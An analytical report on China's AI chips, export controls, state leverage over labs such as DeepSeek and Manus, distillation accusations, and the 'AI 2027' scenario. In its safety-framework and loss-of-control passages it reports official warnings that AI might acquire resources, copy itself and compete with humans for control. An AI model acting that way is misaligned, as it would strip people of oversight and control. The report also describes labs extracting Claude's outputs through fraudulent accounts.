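The programme's most difficult goal is a machine for extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. A lithography machine prints circuit patterns on silicon with light, and a shorter wavelength can print finer lines. Chinese factories use deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, whose light has a wavelength of 193 nanometres. The better "immersion" models put a film of water between lens and silicon to sharpen the image. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, as Lee (2026) explains in *Can China’s chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?*

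SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, has no EUV machines, so it exposes the same layer of a chip several times with slightly different patterns. This lets it make 7-nanometre-class chips (the number is a marketing label for a generation). But each extra exposure takes time and can be misaligned, and the method becomes less and less competitive from the 5-nanometre class onwards, according to *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026).

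An EUV machine makes its light by firing a laser at tens of thousands of droplets of molten tin per second. Air and glass absorb the light, so it has to travel through a vacuum and bounce off mirrors. The German company Zeiss makes these mirrors for ASML. If such a mirror were as large as the Earth, its biggest bump would be the size of a toy car, according to heise online's *China is said to have a functioning EUV lithography system*.

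In December 2025 Reuters reported that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype EUV machine early that year. Former ASML engineers, some working under false names, had built it partly from pieces of older machines. It fills almost a whole factory floor and produces EUV light, but at the time of the report it had not made a working chip. The government wants it to make working chips by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic, according to Jacobs in *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*.

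A working chip would still be a long way from mass production. Chinese institutes cannot yet match Zeiss's mirrors, and the light has to be much brighter. In autumn 2026 the start-up Landau Flint exhibited a Chinese EUV light source. The company lists one model at just over 15 watts, while commercial machines need hundreds, according to *Китай впервые показал прототип собственного источника EUV-излучения для передовой литографии* (2026). Each wafer (the silicon disc that holds the chips) needs a fixed dose of light, so a dim source makes the machine slow. An ASML machine prints about 160 wafers an hour with a 250-watt source, and would print about ten with 15 watts. Landau Flint's staff expect to start series production of their source in three to five years.

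ASML had a working EUV prototype in 2001, but its customers didn't begin commercial production with EUV until 2018 and 2019. China can probably get from prototype to production faster, because it knows the method works and has hired people who have used it. But Gilli and colleagues argue that dismantling a machine teaches engineers little about how to keep thousands of interdependent processes within tolerances that are often smaller than an atom. That difficulty would remain even if China had a complete EUV machine. The US Commerce Department told ASML in June 2026 that it suspected one had reached China. ASML denies this, and nobody has published evidence of it.

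China's home-made immersion DUV machines are less spectacular but will matter more over the next few years. Aishengna, a state-owned company in Shanghai, has begun producing them and plans to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*. ASML sells more than a hundred a year, and its machines are better. The Chinese machines won't let SMIC print finer features than it already can, but they would give it a fallback if the Dutch government stopped ASML from selling or repairing machines in China.

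### How good the chips are, and how many there are

The table compares Huawei's chips with Nvidia's. All figures except the H200's speed come from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. The article lists the H200's speed as 4, which includes the speedup from skipping zeros, a shortcut that training runs rarely use.

| Chip | Release | 8-bit operations per second (quadrillions) | Memory (GB) | Memory speed (TB/s) |
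|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | late 2023 | 2 | 141 | 4.8 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | early 2026 | 1 | 128 | 1.6 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | late 2026 | 1 | 144 | 4.0 |
| Nvidia R200 | late 2026 | 17.5 | 288 | 19.2 |
| Huawei Ascend 960DT | early 2027 (planned) | 2 | 288 | 9.6 |

Industry analysts told the Associated Press that the Ascend 950 series is by some measures roughly comparable to the H200. The 950DT's memory is comparable, but both versions of the 950 calculate only half as fast as the H200. Epoch AI expects Huawei to stay three to four years behind Nvidia until at least 2030. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has told investors that Chinese chips are only two years behind and that the real problem is making enough of them.

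China's output of AI chips is growing quickly from a low base. Huawei shipped 812,000 in 2025, according to figures from the Chinese news site Guancha cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*. Alibaba's chip subsidiary T-Head shipped 265,000, and Cambricon and Baidu's Kunlunxin shipped about 116,000 each. Nvidia still sold 2.2 million in China that year. The Wall Street Journal's sources expect about 1.5 million chips from Huawei in 2026, half of them from the 950 series. But Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 2026 output will provide less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's.

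SMIC also makes many defective chips. Heffernan reports that the Center for a New American Security estimated in September 2026 that 26% of the chips on SMIC's 7-nanometre wafers work, compared with 90% at TSMC in Taiwan. At those rates, a wafer with room for 80 large processors would yield about 21 working ones at SMIC and 72 at TSMC.

The shortage is probably due more to memory than to the lack of advanced factory capacity that Liang blames. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* puts SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026. Even at a 26% yield, 20,000 wafers a month would provide about five million good processor dies a year. That would be enough for 2.5 million Ascend 910Cs, Huawei's main chip of 2025, which use two dies each.

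Each 910C also needs eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory. SemiAnalysis estimates that Chinese companies stockpiled 13 million stacks before American restrictions took effect in December 2024, including seven million that Samsung shipped in a single month. The Decoder's *Huawei’s AI chip production reportedly faces a critical shortage of high-bandwidth memory* gives these estimates and adds that the stockpile would last until about the end of 2025.

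CXMT, the leading Chinese maker of working memory, is supposed to fill the gap. SemiAnalysis expected it to make enough memory in 2026 for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend chips. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* estimated enough for 600,000 chips, assuming that 70% of the output would be usable. Only a fifth of the output is usable, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. At that yield, the AI Frontiers estimate falls to about 175,000 chips. If Huawei does ship 1.5 million chips in 2026, most of their memory must come from leftover stocks, from foreign suppliers by indirect routes, or from the slower type that Huawei developed for the 950PR.

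China as a whole has less AI computing power than Google. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Google holds the equivalent of about five million H100s, a quarter of the world total. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's total at 2.7 million by counting chips and 2.8 million by counting the work they do. The agreement between these estimates adds only limited support, because the second assumes that 20% of China's chips are working at any time. It would be 5.6 million if 10% were working and 1.9 million if 30% were. China's official figure of 2,592 exaflops is better support, as it equals about 2.6 million H100s if the figure refers to 16-bit operations.

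The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has a higher estimate of 4.6 million, including about a million that Chinese companies rent abroad. It expects 8.8 million in 2027, with American-designed chips providing about 65% of the capacity, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. On that forecast, Chinese designs would supply about a third of Chinese companies' computing power after more than a decade of state investment.

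### Turning down Nvidia

Despite this shortage, Beijing has discouraged companies from buying the American chips that Washington allows. Lutnick said in 2025 that selling China only Nvidia's "fourth best" product would keep it dependent on American technology. Ding and other senior officials took this as an insult, according to the Wall Street Journal's sources. Regulators privately told companies to stop buying Nvidia's chips and publicly questioned the chips' security. AP's *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026) reports that Beijing was already steering buyers to Huawei by the time Washington approved the H200. The investment firm Bernstein expects Nvidia's share of the Chinese market to fall from 40% in 2025 to 8% in 2026, and Huawei's to reach 50%.

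This policy deprives China of much computing power. Of the roughly 880,000 chips of the H200's class that Washington had approved, perhaps 80,000 had arrived by October 2026. An H200 calculates twice as fast as an Ascend 950, so the missing 800,000 would have provided as much computing power as 1.6 million Ascend 950s, about double what Huawei planned to make in 2026. American conditions also delayed sales, so Beijing is not responsible for the whole shortfall. But Chinese companies are clearly short of chips. Tencent's president has said that its model training will slow down, and Alibaba's chief executive expects his company's shortage to worsen over the next two years.

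Keeping Nvidia out adds little to Huawei's sales today, because Huawei already sells every chip it can make. Eric Xu, its rotating chairman, says the company cannot meet even Chinese demand. The usual argument for such a sacrifice, that a young industry needs protected sales to improve, is therefore weak here.

Beijing gains mostly in software and planning. Developers have written AI programs for Nvidia's CUDA software for almost two decades, and moving to Huawei's equivalent is slow, tedious work that few would do if they could buy Nvidia chips. DeepSeek did it for its V4 model in April 2026, with help from Huawei's engineers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. Chipmakers can also build factories with more confidence if they know that Nvidia won't return even if US policy changes. And if China doesn't rely on American chips, suddenly losing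 access to them would do it less harm.

Whether this trade-off makes sense depends on when AGI arrives. Liang expects the shortage of capacity to ease in about five years. If AGI comes in the 2030s, China may by then have an industry that no foreign government can cut off. If it comes in 2028, Beijing will have turned down computing power in the years when it mattered most. The policy is at least easy to reverse, since many H200s are reportedly in storage in Hong Kong and officials could let them in if the shortage became too severe.

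### Can electricity make up for weaker chips?

China added more than eight times as much generating capacity as the United States in 2025, according to Heffernan. Much of it is solar and wind, which generate power only part of the time, but China's advantage is still large. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has argued that China could simply connect four or ten times as many chips "because energy's free". ChinaTalk's *Not All Compute is Created Equal* quotes and disputes this claim.

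Chip analyst Dylan Patel and his colleagues estimated in April 2025 that Huawei's CloudMatrix system, which links 384 Ascend 910Cs, performs 300 quadrillion 16-bit operations a second and draws 559 kilowatts. A rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips performs 180 quadrillion and draws 145 kilowatts. Suppose that a company trains a model in 100 days with 5 × 10²⁶ operations, about as many as the largest known runs of 2025, and that its chips average 40% of their top speed.

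| | Huawei CloudMatrix | Nvidia Blackwell rack |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per trillion operations at top speed | 1.86 joules | 0.81 joules |
| Chips needed | 185,000 | 58,000 |
| Average power | 270 megawatts | 117 megawatts |
| Electricity for the run | 647 gigawatt-hours | 280 gigawatt-hours |
| Electricity bill | $36 million | $25 million |

The Huawei system uses 2.3 times as much energy for the same work. The electricity bill is based on prices of 5.6 cents per kilowatt-hour in China and 9.1 cents in the United States, which the Financial Times reported in November 2025. The newspaper also reported that some Chinese provinces cut power bills by up to half for large data centres that use Chinese chips. The extra $11 million is small compared with the cost of the chips, so using more electricity can make up for their inefficiency.

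It cannot make up for the scarcity of chips. The run would occupy 185,000 chips, almost a quarter of what Huawei shipped in 2025, and ChinaTalk points out that Chinese companies compete for these chips, so no laboratory is likely to get that many. Using more chips also requires more connections and leads to more breakdowns. Power does not limit China now, since at the same consumption per chip, all 1.5 million chips that Huawei may ship in 2026 would draw only 2.2 gigawatts.

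Electricity could matter more as a limit on the United States. Heffernan cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that American data centres will be short 49 gigawatts of power by 2028, enough to run about 24 million of the Blackwell chips in the example. If the forecast is right and Chinese factories have solved their memory problem by then, China could narrow the gap while American companies wait for grid connections. Both conditions are uncertain, and American companies are already building their own gas plants to avoid the wait.

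### Rare earths and American chip policy

China has leverage of its own through rare earths, 17 metals whose uses include strong magnets for cars, missiles and the motors in chipmaking machines. They are not especially rare, but refining them is difficult and dirty, and other countries left most of it to China. In 2024 China mined 60% of the world's rare earths for magnets and refined 91%, according to International Energy Agency figures in The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026).

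Beijing first used minerals as a direct response to chip controls in December 2024, when it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States after Washington restricted sales of memory chips and chipmaking equipment to China. In April 2025, after President Trump announced new tariffs, Beijing began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. Within weeks, some Western car factories had to stop work because they lacked magnets.

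The rules of October 2025 went much further and resembled America's foreign direct product rule. A company anywhere in the world would have needed Beijing's permission to export a product if Chinese rare earths made up more than 0.1% of its value, or if its makers had used Chinese refining technology. The rules also barred sales to foreign militaries, according to Antena 3's *China suspendă mai multe restricții în exportul de pământuri rare*. Beijing planned to review exports for advanced chipmaking case by case, so in principle it could have delayed supplies to TSMC or ASML.

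Trump threatened a 100% tariff and a ban on exports of critical software (Tom's Hardware, *China suspends rare-earth export control measures*). He met Xi in Busan, South Korea, three weeks after the October rules, and both governments backed down. China suspended the October rules and its ban on gallium and the other minerals for a year, but kept the licence requirements from April.

These controls have changed American chip policy at least twice. Lutnick said that the return of the H20 in July 2025 was part of the deal on magnets. Washington also lifted a ban on selling chip-design software to China that it had imposed only weeks earlier. After Busan it postponed a rule that would have extended its export blacklist to the subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies, according to Antena 3's *China ridică temporar restricțiile*. The rule would have stopped those companies from buying through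 subsidiaries with different names, one of the simplest ways around American export controls. Fear of retaliation may also have prevented other measures without leaving a public record. Lutnick warned of a trade war when other officials wanted to act against chip smuggling in November 2026, which suggests that it did.

But Beijing did not get what it most needed. In the trade talks it asked Washington to loosen its rules on high-bandwidth memory, but Washington kept them in place. The truce also did not bring Chinese companies Nvidia's Blackwell chips or stop the American rule of 16 November 2026 on data centres abroad. Beijing threatened countermeasures over that rule, yet eight days later it extended its concession on gallium, germanium and antimony until 27 January 2027. The suspension of the October rules now runs until 10 January, when the wider trade truce also ends.

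These short extensions let Beijing renew the threat every few weeks. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) notes that the bans on sales to the American military remain in force. Ordinary buyers still need licences. Rare-earth exports to the United States in the first half of 2026 were about 20% below their 2022–2024 average, according to customs data in 24 Канал's *Торгова війна на паузі*.

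China's threat to withhold rare earths will weaken over time, because it encourages other countries to build refineries, much as American chip controls encourage Huawei to develop its own chips. In July 2025 the Pentagon bought a stake in the American rare-earth producer MP Materials and guaranteed it a minimum price. The United States is very unlikely to catch up within the ten months that Trump predicted in November 2026, because China makes 94% of the world's rare-earth magnets and new refineries take years to build. Until those refineries are running, any American official who wants stricter chip controls has to consider which American factories might run out of magnets.

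## DeepSeek and Beijing's hold on its AI companies

Beijing planned and funded China's chip industry, but not DeepSeek. Liang Wenfeng founded the company in 2023 with profits from his hedge fund, High-Flyer. According to BGR's *Who Owns DeepSeek, The Chinese AI Company?*, DeepSeek used Nvidia chips that the fund had stockpiled before the American export controls of 2022.

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that works through a problem step by step before it answers. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's reasoning model o1 on benchmarks and cost $2.20 per million output tokens (words or parts of words), compared with $60 for o1, according to Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1*. A week later Nvidia lost $589 billion of market value in one day because investors feared that AI would need fewer chips. President Trump called R1 a wake-up call. Beijing had not picked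 DeepSeek as a national champion, though Premier Li Qiang invited its founder, Liang Wenfeng, to a consultation on the day of the release.

### What the training cost covered

Newspapers widely reported that DeepSeek had built its model for less than $6 million. That figure comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) and applies to V3, the general model that DeepSeek turned into R1. DeepSeek counted the hours its H800 chips had run and assumed a rent of $2 per chip-hour. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports the additional computing for R1. The two main training stages used 512 chips for about 198 and 80 hours, and preparing examples took another 5,000 chip-hours.

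| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: main training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.33 million |
| V3: learning to handle longer texts | 119,000 | $0.24 million |
| V3: final adjustments | 5,000 | $0.01 million |
| R1: training in reasoning | about 147,000 | $0.29 million |
| Total | about 2,935,000 | $5.87 million |

DeepSeek stated that the V3 figure leaves out earlier research and trial runs, and it also leaves out salaries. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debates* estimated that the company had access to about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, that its servers had cost about $1.6 billion, and that running them cost another $944 million. High-Flyer uses some of the same machines for trading, so these totals aren't the cost of R1 either. But a competitor would need a similar stock of machines, and the staff to use them, before it could repeat the $5.9 million run.

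Some American commentators suspected DeepSeek of lying about the smaller figure, but Epoch AI found no evidence of that. Training takes about six operations per token for each parameter in use. V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one token, so the main run needed about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek's 2,048 chips could do that in the reported 55 days at 23% of their top speed. Epoch AI found 23% unimpressive and wondered why the run had cost so much.

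V3 cost little to train partly because it uses only a small part of the model for each token. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports that Meta's Llama 3.1, which uses all its 405 billion parameters for every token, took 30.8 million hours on better chips, 11 times as many as V3, and performed no better. The paper concludes that export controls cannot completely stop a country from building models near the frontier. That is true, but DeepSeek had bought thousands of American chips before it trained V3. Liang himself said that his problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money.

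### Invitations, travel permits and state money

On 17 February 2025, four weeks after the release of R1, Xi Jinping met the heads of China's leading private companies. Liang attended, along with Ren Zhengfei, the founder of Huawei, and Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba. Xi told them it was time for private companies to show what they could do and to serve the country. Ma's presence was a reminder of what could happen to companies that did not. In 2020 regulators had stopped the share sale of his finance company, Ant Group, and they spent the next year disciplining the technology industry.

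In March 2025 Chinese officials reportedly advised AI executives not to visit the United States, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*. By May 2026 some founders, executives and researchers at private companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, needed official approval for any trip abroad. Beijing had long applied such rules to nuclear scientists and managers of state companies. Unnamed sources in The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms* said that officials choose which people in AI to restrict by their importance to the country, not only by rank or employer.

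In September 2026 the authorities began telling some AI and chip executives that their spouses and children needed approval too, even for short trips, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). The accounts of these permits rest on anonymous sources, but a related measure is public. Since 15 September officials have been able to stop people deemed a danger to China's industrial or technological security from leaving the country, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026).

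The permits make it harder for American companies to hire Chinese researchers or learn from them. They also give ambitious engineers a reason to leave China early, before anyone considers them important, and give Chinese researchers abroad a reason not to return. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, joked in ACS's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war* that going back to China might now be a one-way journey.

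Pressure to use Chinese chips delayed the successor to DeepSeek's R1 model by months, if an August 2025 Financial Times report is right. According to the newspaper's sources, officials encouraged DeepSeek to train the model on Huawei's chips, but the training runs kept failing even after Huawei sent engineers to help. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Huawei's for running the finished model. The effort was not wasted, since DeepSeek later adapted its V4 model to Huawei's software.

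Washington is now adding to the same pressure. After the November 2026 US rule on renting chips abroad, executives at Tencent and Alibaba told investors that Chinese laboratories would need more domestic chips. Bob Chen, a Shanghai venture capitalist, published an essay called "China's AI Models Face Their Darkest Hour". It spread widely in the industry before it was taken down, according to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*.

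The state has also become a shareholder in DeepSeek. The company raised about $15 billion in its second funding round from Tencent, the battery maker CATL and others. State investors supplied 27% of that money, or about $4 billion, according to BGR, including some $150 million from the national AI fund. That figure is their share of the round, not of the company, which Liang still runs. DeepSeek once needed the government only to leave it alone, but it now reportedly wants to list its shares in Shanghai, which would require regulators' approval.

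### How Beijing undid the sale of Manus

One start-up, Butterfly Effect, tried to leave China. It makes Manus, an AI agent that carries out tasks such as research or coding on its own, and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. In summer 2025, after an American venture capital firm had led a funding round, the company moved its headquarters to Singapore and laid off staff in China. Meta announced in December that it was buying the company for more than $2 billion.

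China's commerce ministry announced an assessment of the deal on 8 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of the Foreign Investment Security Review Mechanism issued prohibition decision*. In March the authorities barred two of the founders from leaving China. On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planning body, announced that it was prohibiting the purchase and ordering the parties to revoke it. The announcement was one sentence long, and Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026) gives no reasons beyond "laws and regulations".

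The commission used rules from 2021 that let it review foreign investment for threats to national security. Zhou (2026), a Beijing lawyer, writes in *The Meta-Manus deal* that this was probably the first publicly reported use of the rules to forbid a foreign purchase in AI. The legal basis was uncertain because the rules cover investment inside China, and Meta had bought a Singaporean company. Trivium China's *China blocks Meta’s Manus acquisition using foreign investment security review* suggests Beijing might argue that the original Chinese company still had a presence in the country, or that its technology should never have left. The second argument would apply to many more start-ups than the first.

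Many observers doubted that Beijing could enforce the order. Meta had already built Manus's technology into its own products. The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus* reports that a person briefed on the decision told the Financial Times that a finished deal was hard to unwind. The person said the order was mainly a warning to others, and a bargaining chip before Xi's summit with Trump.

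Meta gave in anyway. By June it had cut Manus off from its data systems and told staff to phase the product out, while Manus's founders looked for $1 billion to buy the company back (Stan, 2026, *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*). On 11 August Manus told users that it was becoming independent again. It would delete some users' data from the period since 29 December, when Meta took over (*Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal*, 2026).

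Nobody has explained publicly why Meta complied, but Beijing had two obvious means of pressure. Two of Manus's founders were in China and could not leave. Meta also earned about $18 billion from advertisers in China in 2024, nine times the price of Manus, although Facebook is blocked there. A company with no people or customers in China would have been much harder to coerce.

The order changed who controls one AI company and probably discouraged similar sales. Its long-term effect on Chinese AI is less clear. Trivium China says that if Beijing lets companies leave, DeepSeek could be next, but if it punishes them too harshly, founders will start their companies elsewhere.

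### The levers that apply to every company

Beijing has several permanent powers over all Chinese AI laboratories, so it can influence one without an emergency. The most important of these powers is registration. Since August 2023, any company offering the Chinese public a chatbot or other generative AI able to influence opinion has had to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. By the end of March 2025, the regulator had registered 346 such services.

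The content rules require AI output to reflect "core socialist values" and forbid anything that incites people to overthrow the state. A 2024 technical standard turned these rules into a test. The company prepares at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and at least 90% of a random sample of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a list of forbidden questions and answer at least 95% of a list of permitted ones. Many of the permitted questions are about Chinese politics and history, so a company can't pass by having its model avoid these subjects.

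These rules apply to services for the Chinese public and exempt research and development, so a laboratory can train a model of any size and use it internally without registering it. A government that feared AGI, or wanted to take charge of it, would need to know about a model before its release. China's registration system gives officials little information about unreleased models, though their informal contacts with laboratories may give them more.

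In October 2026 Beijing proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including large language models, agents and computing clusters, which would also give it power over their release abroad. Days later a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese lab, had registered to publish their models openly and license them overseas. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) explains that the controls cover the transfer of the technology itself, for instance to run a model on servers abroad. Foreigners may still use Chinese models through websites and apps without restriction.

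Beijing can now hold back new models, but it can't recall those that thousands of people have already downloaded. Catherine Thorbecke argues in The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that Beijing is still allowing open releases while making clear that it could stop them. Foreign start-ups that depend on Chinese models are therefore exposed to Beijing's decisions, much as Chinese laboratories are exposed to Washington's decisions about chips.

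The Communist Party is also present inside companies. Its constitution requires a party branch wherever three or more members work, and company law requires employers to accommodate one. In a private company, the branch has no formal vote on business decisions, but it oversees whether the company obeys the law and party policy, and it gives officials a channel to senior staff.

Small state shareholdings can give the government more formal power. In 2021 a company part-owned by the internet regulator's investment fund bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and appointed one of its three directors. Investors call such a stake a golden share because its rights are out of proportion to its size. Analysts of American policy use the term soft nationalization for control through rules and minority stakes without outright ownership, and China had such control in place before anyone had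 built a frontier model.

### Is Beijing racing to AGI?

Beijing holds its AI companies tightly, but the evidence that it is pushing them towards AGI is mixed. Some observers think China's leaders want to reach AGI before the United States, while others think they mainly want to spread useful AI through the economy, and both groups can quote Chinese documents to support their view.

In its 2017 AI plan, the State Council aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making group of about two dozen people, called for attention to the development of AGI and its risks. The city of Beijing issued measures to promote AGI a month later. At a Politburo study session in April 2025, Xi called for a "new whole-nation system" in AI. The phrase means concentrating the state's resources on one goal, as China did to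 build its atomic bomb.

In the same speech, Xi demanded self-reliance in chips and basic software, and a strong focus on applications. The policies that followed mostly emphasised applications. "AI Plus", the State Council's programme of August 2025, aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach over 70% of their potential users by 2027 and over 90% by 2030. It covers factories, shops, schools, hospitals and government offices, but does not mention AGI. The five-year plan of March 2026 mentions AGI only in a promise to "explore development paths" for it, as Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* points out.

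Transformer argues that American companies have exaggerated the race because doing so helps them get contracts and avoid regulation. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, says in Transformer that the party has long asked what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals within five years. The planning commission compares AI to steam engines and electricity, which made countries rich as they spread. The Chinese term for AGI means roughly "general-purpose AI", so an official who uses it may be thinking of a versatile tool rather than a machine that replaces every expert.

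How Beijing allocates money and chips is better evidence of its aims than the wording of its documents, because leaders can hide an aim in a document more easily than they can hide a large programme. Xi has used the whole-nation approach for chips but has done nothing similar for AGI. A state AGI project would need central control of the country's scattered computing power, and the government had not moved to establish it when Transformer made its case in 2026.

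That argument has since become weaker. The October 2026 guidelines for linking the national computing hubs would make it easier to direct much of the country's computing capacity to one user, but the network is meant to serve many customers, and the government has not announced any single large training run. The argument is also weak because several Chinese founders, including Liang, openly want to build AGI. State support for chips, power and data centres helps them whatever officials intend, so China can be in a race to AGI even if its government has not decided to enter one.

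On balance, the second reading is more convincing for the government and the first for some of the companies. The two would align only if top leaders changed their minds.

Chinese official texts treat very powerful AI mostly as a danger. The national AI Safety Governance Framework of September 2024 warned that AI might one day acquire resources on its own, copy itself and compete with humans for control. The second version, a year later, made preventing loss of control one of its principles. At Davos in January 2025, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang compared safety to a car's brakes, which a driver needs before accelerating. Either government's use of the word "superintelligence" is a poor guide to its plans. Washington has used the term for AI in general since September 2026, so a Chinese diplomat who repeats it may not mean a machine far more capable than people.

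The party has strong reasons to speed up AI development. China's workforce is ageing and shrinking, and automation could keep the economy growing. The armed forces expect AI to change how wars are fought. The party is also bound to see a threat to its hold on power in what Americans have publicly said they would do with a lead in AI. In 2024 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, described a strategy in which democracies restrict their rivals' access to chips, build superior AI-enhanced armed forces, and share the economic benefits with authoritarian countries that become democratic.

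Beijing also fears losing control. AI could escape human control, put many people out of work or help them organise. A private founder with AGI would be a rival to the party, and its treatment of Jack Ma shows how it deals with much weaker rivals. This fear may make Beijing cautious, as observers often assume, but the party could also respond by taking over the leading laboratory and continuing its work. The measures of 2025 and 2026 fit the second response better, because almost all of them tighten control over people and companies, and none limits how capable a model may become.

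American talk of a race affects China's debate over AI safety rules. At a 2025 conference in Shanghai, a Chinese participant said the new American AI plan, which opens with a race for "global dominance", had made life very hard for people in China who wanted such rules, according to Transformer. One remark is thin evidence, but the effect is plausible.

### The accusations of distillation

American companies and officials accuse Chinese laboratories of catching up by copying. In distillation, a laboratory sends a stronger model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model on them. This can take little data, as DeepSeek's method for R1 shows. After the main reasoning stage, the company trained the base model on about 805,000 worked examples, mostly from its own models, averaging 5,355 tokens each. The total was about 4.3 billion tokens, or 0.03% of the number V3 was trained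 on. Epoch AI thinks the ease of distillation explains why OpenAI hides its models' full reasoning from users.

OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had signs of distillation by DeepSeek. Anthropic made the most detailed public accusation in February 2026, saying that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It also said that DeepSeek had sometimes asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer step by step, which produces the kind of data used to train reasoning models. In April the White House's science office accused groups, most of them Chinese, of industrial-scale distillation.

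Anthropic said it linked the accounts to the companies through network addresses and patterns in the requests, but it did not publish the records that would let others check. It also competes with these companies and lobbies for stricter chip controls. Still, OpenAI separately made similar claims, and buying access through resellers is common in China because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI sells there.

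Chinese officials rejected the American charges as baseless. DeepSeek gave a narrower answer in the version of the R1 paper that Nature published in September 2025, saying that V3's pretraining used ordinary web pages and e-books, some of which contained text written by OpenAI's models, and that it had not added such text on purpose. By autumn 2026 each government was accusing the other side of stealing AI capabilities. In October Beijing objected to American restrictions on DeepSeek (China Daily, *China opposes US restrictions on DeepSeek*, 2026).

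Beijing may have its own doubts about DeepSeek and Moonshot. Gizmodo reported in September 2026 that China's internet regulator was checking whether the two companies had passed their users' questions to Claude. Other outlets carried the report second-hand, and the regulator has not published any findings. If the report is true, officials are probably worried about Chinese data going to an American company.

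Large-scale distillation has very likely happened, but it explains only part of Chinese progress. DeepSeek's alleged 150,000 exchanges are less than a fifth of the number of examples in R1's final training set, and they cannot explain V3's efficient design, which DeepSeek published in detail. Copying may have mattered much more for MiniMax, which had an alleged 13 million exchanges. The accusations matter for policy regardless of how much copying helped, because American companies now try harder to block Chinese users. Chen told AFP that the blocking and the new chip rules together are a "total lockdown" in the short term.

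### What "AI 2027" expected of China

In April 2025 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published "AI 2027", a detailed scenario of how AGI might arrive. In it, China's leader becomes convinced in mid-2026 that the country is losing the race and nationalises AI research. The best companies join a collective led by the fictional "DeepCent", and researchers move to a heavily guarded site next to the Tianwan nuclear power plant. "AI 2027" presents this as one plausible path, not a firm prediction, but it is specific enough to compare with events.

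| | "AI 2027", second half of 2026 | The record by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Pool their work under DeepCent | DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, MiniMax and others compete |
| Computing power | About half of China's total serves the collective; over 80% of new chips go to one site | Spread over many companies and eight national hubs, with plans to link the hubs |
| Researchers | Live and work in a secure zone | Stay at their companies; many need approval to travel abroad |
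| Methods | Shared within the collective | Laboratories publish models for anyone to download, subject to registration |
| Distance behind the US | About six months | About seven months on average from 2023 to 2025 |

The scenario was right about China's position and the state's growing concern with leaks, but it was wrong about the merger. A secret project could exist, since the Shenzhen laboratory for chipmaking machines stayed out of the news for most of a year after completing its prototype. But that laboratory did not need half the country's AI chips. If that many had gone to one site, Chinese companies could hardly have kept serving their customers and releasing new models as they did throughout 2026.

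Beijing also has reasons not to merge its laboratories. Almost three-quarters of DeepSeek's second funding round came from private investors, who would not pay for a state project. Competition among the laboratories has produced cheap models that developers in many countries depend on, and merging the laboratories at a guarded site would end that. In the scenario, the leader accepts such losses because he believes AGI is close, but there is no public sign that Xi believes this.

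If he came to believe it, he could act faster in 2027 than he could have in 2025. The state now has money in DeepSeek, has a list of key researchers and can stop them from leaving. It also showed with Manus that it can undo a completed deal with one of the largest American companies in about fifteen weeks.

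## The proposal for an American Manhattan Project for AGI

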